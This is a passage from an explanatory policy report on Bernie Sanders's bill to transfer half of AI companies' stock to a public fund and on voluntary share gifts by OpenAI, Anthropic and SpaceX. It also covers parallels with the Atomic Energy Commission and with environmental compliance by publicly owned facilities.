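Blocking votes would also do less to stop a dangerous product than Sanders suggests. Shareholders vote on matters such as directors and mergers, not on whether to release a model. Executives make that decision, often without asking the board. Directors who held half the seats could block a new proposal, but they would need one more vote to order a halt or fire the chief executive.

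At companies with several classes of stock, the fund would get half of each class. This matters at Anthropic because half of the company in Class A shares alone would carry only about 29 percent of the general vote. Under the bill, Anthropic would issue the fund a second Class F share to match the one the founders control, which would bring the fund up to half of the general vote. Anthropic would also issue new Class T stock, which elects a majority of the board. The commission and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would each have half of the Class T votes, and if they disagreed, the existing directors would normally stay in office.

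### Seven commissioners and five goals

The commission would have a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. At most four could belong to the same party. The president would choose each member from a separate list and appoint them with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would supply four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three, though Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The two leaders would have to consult senior members of the minority about every seat except the chair and vice chair.

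Commissioners and their immediate families could not own stock in a covered company. Nobody who had worked for one in the previous two years could join the commission, and former commissioners could not take a job at one for five years. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. The bill also calls for a yearly report on what commissioners do on company boards, although another clause bars them from sitting on one. The drafters probably meant the directors the commission chooses.

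The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may not hold, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several other commissions with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. The seven commissioners would serve five-year terms that are not staggered, so if the first commissioners took office together, one president could replace the entire commission within a few months.

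The commission would have to manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals, and earning a good return isn't one of them. A commissioner could cite the bill to justify voting for either cheaper models or fewer layoffs.

The fund's directors would have the same five goals. Corporate directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. At public benefit corporations like Anthropic and OpenAI, they must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The bill would let the fund's directors pursue the fund's goals even where that hurts the company financially, and would shield them from lawsuits for doing so. If they kept a data centre closed for environmental reasons, private shareholders would bear half the cost and could not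 sue them for it.

The commission could not use its votes at competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. The rule is sensible for an owner of half of every company in an industry, but it could also stop the commission from getting rivals to slow down together.

### Where $1,000 a person would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, three times as much as Norway's, but it doesn't list the companies behind the figure. If $7 trillion is half, the AI businesses must be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX come to about $4.95 trillion at their latest values, including SpaceX's rocket business. Nvidia's market value first passed $5 trillion in October 2025. The other $4 trillion or so would have to come from other chipmakers, data centre companies and the AI businesses inside Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon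 and Meta, and those AI businesses have no share price of their own. A good part of the estimate is therefore guesswork, though it isn't absurd. It also assumes that investors would pay as much for these companies after the breakups, the matching shares and the new directors as they did before.

Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the fund would hold shares, which it can't distribute to households, and under the bill no payout may require selling them.

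The fund could get cash from dividends. A company must pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in 2024. Most AI companies pay little or nothing because they are spending their money on data centres. If they paid 0.5 percent of their value in dividends, the fund would get $35 billion, or roughly $100 a person.

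The commission could also sell shares, since the bill doesn't forbid it. Raising $350 billion would take almost four sales a year, each the size of Anthropic's record listing. The fund would own 47.5 percent of each company after the first year and about 30 percent after ten, so it would soon lose the blocking vote that Sanders wants. The companies could instead buy back equal numbers of shares from the fund and from private owners. That would keep the fund's stake at half, but it would cost the companies the same $700 billion as the dividends.

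The remaining option is for the Treasury to keep the shares and borrow $350 billion a year, which would increase a federal deficit of around $2 trillion by more than a sixth.

The bill authorises Congress to spend the money on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, but it doesn't promise anyone $1,000. Congress would divide up the money each year, much as Alaska's legislature does. The government has arranged less for its current shareholdings, whose income has no defined use, as Patrick Schena, a scholar of sovereign wealth funds, noted in Fortune (2026).

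Sanders's office also says that if these companies lose value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have put in no money to lose, but the fund would bear half of any loss in value. If the companies lost 40 percent of their value, the $1,030 would drop to about $620.

### Older proposals for taxes paid in stock

The idea of taking tax in shares is older than the Sanders bill. In the 1970s the Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-run funds. The funds would have slowly gained control of the most profitable companies. After years of protest from business, Sweden adopted a much weaker version in 1984, in which the funds bought shares with tax money. A new government abolished it in the early 1990s.

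Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman propose a far milder tax in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2022). Every listed or large private company based in a G20 country would pay 0.2 percent of the value of its stock each year, and could pay in new shares. A company short of cash could therefore still pay the tax, and no one would have to value private companies, because 0.2 percent of a company's shares is worth 0.2 percent of the total value of its stock.

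Governments could sell the shares immediately, so the tax would produce cash and no lasting control. Applied to $14 trillion of AI business, it would raise $28 billion a year, or about $82 per American. If the government kept the shares instead, it would take nearly 350 years to reach the 50 percent stake that Sanders wants at once.

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz applied the method to AI in *Sharing the Algorithm*, which proposes a tax on generative AI companies, payable in stock. Bearer-Friend had earlier written about taxes that people pay in something other than money, as artists in Mexico can do with paintings. They chose stock mainly so that the public would share in the growth of an industry built partly on the public's work, even if the companies report no profits for years. The Sanders bill also requires payment in stock, but it adds the control that their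 tax would leave out.

### The constitutional objections

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except a tax on income, among the states by population. About 0.9 percent of Americans live in Mississippi, so if this tax counted as direct, about 0.9 percent of it would have to come from there. That can't work because the companies and their owners are mostly elsewhere. The tax can survive only if the courts accept it as an excise, meaning a tax on an activity, and the bill calls it an excise on "systemically important AI activity".

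Supporters have a fairly good precedent. From 1916 to 1926, and again from 1933 to 1945, American companies paid a federal excise on doing business that depended on the value of their capital stock. But the rate was around a tenth of 1 percent, much closer to Saez and Zucman's tax than to the bill's 50 percent. The Supreme Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies in *Moore v. United States* (2024), but it deliberately left open whether Congress may tax wealth or holdings, and taking half of everyone's shares looks a lot like a tax on holdings.

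The other objection is that the government would be taking private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation. Opponents can cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that it was a taking to make raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. Supporters can reply that the raisin programme wasn't a tax, and that courts have almost never treated a tax as a taking, however high the rate. They can add that a company keeps all its assets when it issues new shares.

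That last reply is correct about the company but not about its shareholders, who would lose half the value of their stock and half their votes. Their complaint is stronger because the directors would be free to put public goals first, and the half the shareholders keep would also help pay for those goals. Congress could make the levy look more like an ordinary tax by letting companies pay in cash, but then the public would get no votes. A small yearly tax with no votes attached would have a much better chance in court than the Sanders bill as written.

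### Investment, start-ups and moving abroad

The usual defence of a one-time tax on existing wealth is that it can't discourage investments people have already made, such as Anthropic's data centres. That defence holds only if investors believe the government won't repeat the tax, but the Sanders bill would impose it again whenever a company sells stock or a new company reaches $200 million in receipts.

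That threshold is also abrupt. An AI company that investors value at 20 times its sales would be worth $4 billion at $200 million in sales and would owe nothing. With one more dollar in sales, it would owe half its stock, costing its owners $2 billion. It would have a strong reason to turn away customers, or to sell itself for cash to a larger company that has already paid the tax.

Investors would take this into account from the start. Suppose a venture capitalist pays $10 million for a tenth of a start-up that has a 5 percent chance of being worth $4 billion and will otherwise fail. The stake is worth $20 million on average, but the tax would cut that to $10 million, so the investor could expect only to get the money back, years later. *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called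 the plan "a war on building startups in America". The phrase is heated, but the example above supports his objection. Congress could fix much of the problem by raising the rate gradually with a company's size and by having the fund pay for its matching shares as any other investor would.

A company might also leave the country. American tax law already treats a foreign company as American if it takes over an American company whose former shareholders end up owning at least 80 percent of the foreign one. For AI companies, the bill lowers that threshold to more than 50 percent. A company would also remain American if its managers mostly stayed in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Companies that do substantial business in the country they move to are exempt. Once the fund had its shares, it could vote down most mergers that would take a company abroad.

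These rules would probably stop an existing developer from moving its headquarters on paper, but they wouldn't stop investors from financing the next developer in London or Abu Dhabi. Supporters answer that AI companies can't easily do without the United States, and that keeping half of a very large fortune is still a good reason to start an AI company. That argument is fair for a company that expects to become another Anthropic, but weaker for one hoping to reach $300 million in sales.

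Donald Kimball (2026) raised a different worry in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, published in the Washington Examiner. He argued that a government that owns half of an industry has a reason to make sure it never fails. The bill bars the commission from spending the fund's money on a bailout, but Congress could still use other money, and it would be under heavy pressure to do so if voters' yearly payments depended on these companies.

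Some people who share Bernie Sanders's aims also have doubts about his method. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that they don't outright oppose taking the stock but that there are "better ways to achieve the senator's goals". OpenAI's Sam Altman told the senator at a June meeting that he supported the general principle but not the 50 percent figure, according to an AP report that Euronews (2026) cited.

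### Polls and the bill's prospects

The idea does well in polls that describe it in one sentence. On June 18 and 19, 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69 percent among the 849 people who read that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64 percent among the 841 who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). That five-point gap is within the margin of error for two samples of this size. The gap was larger among Republicans, whose support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

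The Next Web's headline, "Most Americans now say the public should own half," reads too much into the result. The question offered no "don't know" answer, and it didn't mention the breakups, the board seats or that the companies would get nothing in return. It also followed a series of questions about whether AI might take jobs, help make weapons or escape human control. In the same survey, 81 percent supported letting the government block the release of a risky AI system, which would not require public ownership.

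Polls with other wordings have found much less support. A CNBC poll in July asked whether it was appropriate for the federal government to own a portion of US-based companies. Only 19 percent of voters said yes, 49 percent said no and 32 percent were undecided, according to Opinion Today (2026). Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) found similar results the year before, with 56 percent of voters disapproving. Neither question mentioned AI. People seem to like "a fund owned by the American public" far more than "the federal government", although both phrases would describe ownership under the Sanders bill.

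Americans are keener on receiving money from AI companies than on public ownership of them. In July, Verasight asked 1,000 adults to choose as many as they liked from seven ideas for AI policy. Its *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the most popular, at 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey of 56,000 people on 79 economic policies, in which respondents read short arguments for and against each policy before answering. Most of the policies kept majority support, but job training and other labour policies did significantly better than those on ownership and governance.

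None of this has advanced the bill, S. 4825, in Congress. The U.S. Senate record contains only the version that Sanders introduced in June. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

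## Voluntary gifts of shares by AI companies

Congress has not acted on the Sanders bill, but some AI companies have offered to give shares away. OpenAI has discussed giving 5 percent of its stock to the federal government, Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its stock to a fund of its own, and SpaceX has promised shares to millions of children. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed that developers promise to share their gains. It recommended that they make this promise before any of them had a serious chance of making extreme profits.

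### A promise to give away extreme profits

A developer that signed the Windfall Clause would donate part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a tenth of 1 percent of the world's economic output. The rate would rise with profits, as an income tax does:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on the profit in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
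| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion. It would owe 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total, $488.12 billion, is just under 10 percent of its profit.

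At today's scale the Clause would raise very little. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company with a profit of $200 billion, far more than either OpenAI or Anthropic earns, would owe 1 percent of the last $80 billion, or $800 million. A 5 percent stake in the same company would carry a claim on $10 billion of that profit.

The Clause appealed mainly because a company could sign it while the promise still cost almost nothing. If a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of those enormous profits, the promise would have cost it about $650 million in present value. That is only about 60 percent more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

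The low expected cost also makes the gift easier to defend legally. American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts judge a gift by what the directors could expect when they approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody could have counted on it in 2005.

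No frontier developer is known to have signed the Clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on profits, introduced in 2019. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit an ordinary stake instead. By then investors could imagine reaching the cap, so it had begun to limit the returns they could hope for. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would evade the Clause through loopholes or creative accounting, but OpenAI changed its terms openly, after long talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

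O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a tax might be better overall, but argued that the Clause was easier to achieve, because it needs a willing company rather than a political majority, and that its money could go to people in any country. Most offers AI companies have made since then are for Americans only.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the 5 percent talks

Sam Altman offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI in 2025, the news site Semafor reported. He had in mind a cross between Alaska's Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created that year. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a list of policy ideas that the company described as "early and exploratory", included a Public Wealth Fund that would hold donated shares and pay the returns directly to citizens.

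The idea got much more attention in June, after Sanders announced his tax. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman met Sanders and other lawmakers and officials in Washington that week. Trump then told reporters that a partnership between the AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing". According to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, industry supporters had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind.

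Trump's officials disagreed about where the shares should go. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Mueller not to expect normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time", so a fund would have the same trouble paying the public as the one Sanders proposed. Bessent's plan would let each family decide when to sell, once the rules allowed it. But a fund with 5 percent of a company could vote its shares as a block, whereas tens of millions of children with a tiny holding each could hardly act together.

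In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in preliminary talks to give the government a 5 percent stake. The other leading American developers would give the same percentage to a single government vehicle, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). OpenAI had good reasons to want them all to join. If it gave alone, it would have less to offer investors than its competitors, its owners would bear the whole cost, and the government would have a financial interest in one of the companies it regulates.

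The plan would probably have needed an act of Congress, and some Republicans there disliked it. Senator Cynthia Lummis called it a "head-scratcher". An AI lobbyist doubted that any company would make a real effort to bring it about, even those that had spoken in favour of it. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced an agreement.

### How other AI companies responded

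Mueller reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta reacted coolly in June. Google and xAI seem to have taken no public position on the 5 percent plan.

Anthropic was more sympathetic to the aim. In June it published an economic policy framework that touched on sovereign wealth funds and supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI, according to Mueller and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. "Pre-distributive" means people would own assets before AI makes them more valuable, rather than waiting for the government to tax the gains and pass them on. Trump Accounts work this way, but they are only for children, not for workers whose jobs are exposed to AI.

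In October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that 5 percent of its shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. At the first day's closing price in November, those shares were worth about $87 billion, twice the value of the stake OpenAI was discussing in July.

The board may also add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value triples, the fund could reach 13 percent if each rise is measured from the baseline, which gives four steps, or 9 percent if each is measured from the previous step, which gives two.

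Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. It chose this form over a charity so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups. Anthropic named helping workers hurt by AI as one possible cause, and ruled out spending the shares on lobbying or politics.

This structure makes the commitment weaker than it sounds. Shares held by a wholly owned company still belong to Anthropic, so setting up the fund transfers nothing to the public. Other shareholders give something up only when the fund sells its shares or gives them away. Delaware law also generally prevents a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund gives the public no vote. Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, objected that Anthropic's leaders could use the money as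 they saw fit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, three days after the announcement, the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it.

The fund is therefore a very large corporate giving programme and not a public stake, because no government or public body has a claim on it. Nor does any have a claim on the personal pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says that earlier pledges and the new fund together commit about 20 percent of its shares to public benefit, which would be about $350 billion at the first day's value. If all of it were divided equally among Americans, each would get a one-time payment of roughly $1,000. But Anthropic and the other donors will choose the causes, and they may well prefer medical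 research or poor people abroad.

The legal argument for the Windfall Clause does not help Anthropic much, since the cost of giving away $87 billion in shares is neither small nor unlikely. But the company has other protection, because it asked its stockholders to approve the fund and is a public benefit corporation.

### SpaceX's shares for children

SpaceX, which owns xAI, chose Trump Accounts, which Bessent favoured. The government had created nearly 70 million of these accounts by October 2026, more than 60 million of them by enrolling children automatically. The government puts $1,000 into the accounts of citizens born from 2025 through 2028, and anyone may add to any account. In September the Treasury began allowing gifts of individual stocks (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*). A donated share must generally stay in the account for five years or until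 the account's childhood phase ends, whichever comes first.

In October Musk promised every child in America a share of SpaceX. On November 25, SpaceX (2026) announced that it would give each "currently active" account a new Class A share, and Musk agreed to add one of his own. The company warned that the plan depended partly on approvals from the government and other parties. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, is separately giving away more than 2 million shares, starting with children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas.

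At that day's closing price of $127.44, two shares were worth about $255. If all 70 million accounts qualify, the gift is worth nearly $18 billion, or about 1 percent of the company. But SpaceX has not said which accounts it counts as "active". Parents must claim an automatically created account before they can manage it, and only about 27 million accounts held any money on December 1. If SpaceX counted only those, the gift would be worth about $6.9 billion.

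The public announcement also obscures who pays. SpaceX raises no money by issuing its half of the shares, so the cost falls on existing shareholders. Musk owns about 45 percent of the company, Lin noted, and so bears about $4 billion of its $8.9 billion contribution, in addition to the $8.9 billion in shares he is personally giving. The other shareholders bear the remaining $4.9 billion and could not have stopped the gift, because Musk controls about 82 percent of the votes.

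Musk wrote on December 6 that he hoped SpaceX could distribute the first shares "within a week or so". He cannot give away his own shares until June 2027, when his post-listing agreement not to sell or transfer stock expires. He has also promised every child another share each year, but neither he nor SpaceX has explained how that would work, according to *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* (Tronco, 2026).

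Bessent said on November 20 that one of Anthropic's founders would also make a large gift to the accounts in the coming weeks, Reuters reported in *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). He did not name the founder or give an amount, according to EconoTimes.

### What the gifts are worth

The offers look very different once the totals are divided by the number of people who would benefit. The table uses a US population of 340 million.

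| Offer | Total | Per person | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI, at its March valuation of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 per resident | No agreement announced |
| 5 percent of Anthropic, for its own fund | $87 billion | Recipients not chosen | Commitment announced in October |
| Two SpaceX shares per Trump Account | Up to $18 billion | $255 per child | First shares expected in December |
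| Anthropic co-founder's gift | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Announced by Bessent |

The $125 from OpenAI would be a one-time payment. If the government instead kept the shares in a fund and paid out 5 percent a year, as Alaska does, each resident would get about $6 a year, or about $9 at OpenAI's later valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX each gave 5 percent, the payment would be only about $36 a year.

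SpaceX's gift is larger per recipient only because adults get nothing. The $18 billion would come to about $52 each if it were spread over every resident. Leaving adults out also makes the gift poor insurance against job losses. A 50-year-old accountant whose job disappears would receive nothing, and a parent in the same position could not sell a child's shares to pay the rent.

A child who left $255 invested at a return of 7 percent a year would have about $860 after 18 years and $10,500 after 55, before inflation. The government's calculator projects that $1,000 could grow to $243,000 by age 55, but Tronco pointed out that this assumes a return of more than 10 percent a year. At 7 percent, it would grow to about $41,000.

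All of these figures depend on diversification or luck, and a gift of a single stock leaves families relying on luck. SpaceX's share price fell 14 percent in the five weeks between Musk's October promise and the company's announcement, and the holding rule prevents families from selling if it falls further. The computer maker Michael Dell and his wife, Susan, gave 25 million children $250 each, nearly what the two SpaceX shares are worth, but they gave it in cash, which can go into a broad index fund. Brady added that conflict-of-interest rules may bar some workers' families from holding a particular stock, and these families have no way to keep it out of their children's accounts.

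Neither gift would give the public a useful vote. If every account received two SpaceX shares and all the families voted the same way, they would have about 0.2 percent of the votes, against Musk's 82 percent. A government fund with 5 percent of OpenAI would at least be a single shareholder, but the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the board. Neither gift would meet any of the demands of people who want a public stake because AI exposes them to danger.

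### Generosity and self-interest

One advantage of gifts is speed. SpaceX expected to deliver its first shares within a few weeks of announcing them, while the Sanders bill has been in committee since June. A gift also needs no new tax or forced breakup of companies, and it avoids the constitutional challenge that a 50 percent levy would face. Owners who give up shares willingly have no reason to move abroad or stop investing. But most of these advantages apply only to private gifts. OpenAI's offer to the government probably needed Congress to act, as the Sanders bill does.

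The usual objection is that the companies are offering shares to win goodwill. Trump himself predicted that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". At the time, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, so the company was offering shares to a government that was deciding when it could sell its product.

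But Altman's interest in the idea predates that dispute. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value every year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds to all adult citizens. The proposal suggests he believes in public ownership. The 2026 offer was modest by comparison, since two years of that tax would have taken about as much of OpenAI as the one-time gift.

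Fear of the Sanders bill is unlikely to explain a gift of this size. An owner who gives away 5 percent to avoid losing 50 percent comes out ahead only if the gift reduces the chance of that loss by more than about 10 percentage points. With no cosponsors, the bill probably never had a 10 percent chance of passing. Faster approval of new models or milder safety rules would be a much more plausible motive.

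Brady thought Anthropic's fund might be meant to win public support before the company's listing, and the timing fits that objection. Anthropic announced the fund on October 18 and filed for its listing eight days later. By November 20, the company and the selling shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). But there was also a good reason to announce the fund first. Investors who know about a planned gift of 5 percent can pay less for their shares, whereas a surprise gift a month later would have been partly at the new shareholders' expense.

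SpaceX made its pledge months after listing, so it can't have been trying to help its share sale. It may have had local and political motives. Shotwell wrote that her gift would favour children near her home in central Texas, where SpaceX has faced lawsuits and protests. Trump Accounts also carry the president's name, and SpaceX depends heavily on federal contracts and launch permits.

Taxes also make gifts of stock more attractive to founders. Someone who sells $100 of shares that cost almost nothing may owe $23.80 in federal tax on the gain and have $76.20 left to give. A donor who gives the shares directly avoids that tax and can deduct the full $100, as Brady explained. The deduction is limited to a percentage of the donor's income, so it may be worth little to Musk, whose wealth is mostly in stock he hasn't sold. The children pay income tax when they sell, but other taxpayers still cover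 part of the cost of these gifts, with no say in which company's shares the children get.

A gift of $255 is worth the same to a child even if the giver is self-interested, and a company that gives away shares to be liked does no harm if it gets only gratitude. The greater weakness of gifts is that the public can't rely on them. American courts generally don't enforce a bare promise of a gift, so no child could sue if Musk dropped his yearly share. Anthropic's board can decline to add to its fund, and OpenAI never formally made its offer and can withdraw it. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted developers to bind themselves by contract, with someone outside the company able to check the accounts and enforce payment.

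## Public ownership and safety regulation: atomic energy, utilities and AI

If the US government accepted shares in OpenAI, it would own part of a company whose models it also checks for danger. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) combined similar roles for two decades, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety until Congress split it in 1974. Governments also own thousands of power plants, hospitals and water systems that must obey the same environmental laws as private ones, so researchers can compare how well the two groups comply.

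### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and gave the AEC three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) concluded in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency.

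The AEC lent fuel to the commercial reactors but did not own them. It wanted the industry to grow because Congress had made that a national goal and impatient members of Congress were threatening to make the AEC build the plants itself. AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could kill the industry before it got started.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the commission was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The AEC refused to show the advisers'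 report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit before an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but this did not harm the public.

Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisers' reports public and requiring hearings on every reactor. The same law committed the government to pay up to $500 million in damages after an accident, on top of private insurance. This gave the government a financial reason to prevent accidents, but it doesn't seem to have made the AEC much more cautious.

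By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that the building around them might not contain a melted core. Safety therefore depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water, but engineers had barely tested them. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho but diverted money from it to the fast breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small experiments on an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core.

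The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the experiments did not prove that the real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then issued interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem, because it feared a public debate that could slow orders for new plants. Walker and Wellock credit the AEC's regulators with imposing strict requirements that the industry opposed, but the agency's secrecy made it hard for the public to trust that work.

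The AEC's regulators were also short of money. In fiscal 1969 they received $9 million of the $239 million the agency spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors, or 3.8 percent, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). Their share had risen to 14 percent by 1974, but they still had only 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff.

In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and a separate agency took over research and development, and both opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Senate committee wanted the new regulator to have its own safety researchers so that it would not depend on promoters of atomic energy for evidence. But President Richard Nixon had asked for the reorganisation partly to speed up reactor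 licensing during the energy crisis.

NRC (2014) credits the split with ensuring credible oversight, though the agency is not a neutral judge. Four years after the NRC opened, half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so separation alone did not make nuclear power safe. The industry has since complained that an agency responsible only for safety makes reactors too slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power.

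The AEC's conflict came from its mission, not from owning shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department already has a similar conflict because it promotes American technology companies while restricting some of their products. That conflict would remain without a public stake in AI, but a stake would add a financial interest to it.

### How publicly owned plants follow the rules

One of the first accidents the NRC handled was at a federally owned plant. In March 1975 a technician at the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. However, a private company ran Three Mile Island, and two accidents are weak evidence of which kind of owner is safer.

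Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made a much larger comparison. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and about 89 percent of the water utilities.

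They expected public facilities to break the rules more often than private ones. A private company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a city has to persuade voters and politicians to pay for it. Regulators also have less power over a public utility, because the public pays its fines and nobody can shut down a city's only water supply. Public agencies also have political allies. The TVA lost in court when environmental law blocked its Tellico Dam, but then won an exemption from Congress.

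The comparison allowed for differences in size, local income and poverty, earlier violations and the state where each facility was located. The results mostly matched the prediction:

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any clean air violation in a year | About 9 percent more likely |
| High-priority clean air violation | About 20 percent more likely |
| Drinking water health violations | 14 percent more |
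| Drinking water testing and reporting violations | 29 percent more |
| Any punishment after a clean air violation | About 1 percent less likely, not statistically significant |
| Fine after a clean air violation | About 20 percent less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3 percent less likely, not statistically significant |

About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean air rules in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase is only about one percentage point. The gap in clean air violations also stopped being statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large polluter. They argue that the weaker penalty results still count because their data cover nearly every facility, but chance could easily have produced gaps that small. Ownership also was not randomly assigned, so a public hospital may have older boilers and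 poorer patients than a nearby private one, and the study's local averages would capture only some of those differences.

In the earlier *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst also found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act. Konisky nevertheless warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He pointed out that privatisation can reduce accountability, and that governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

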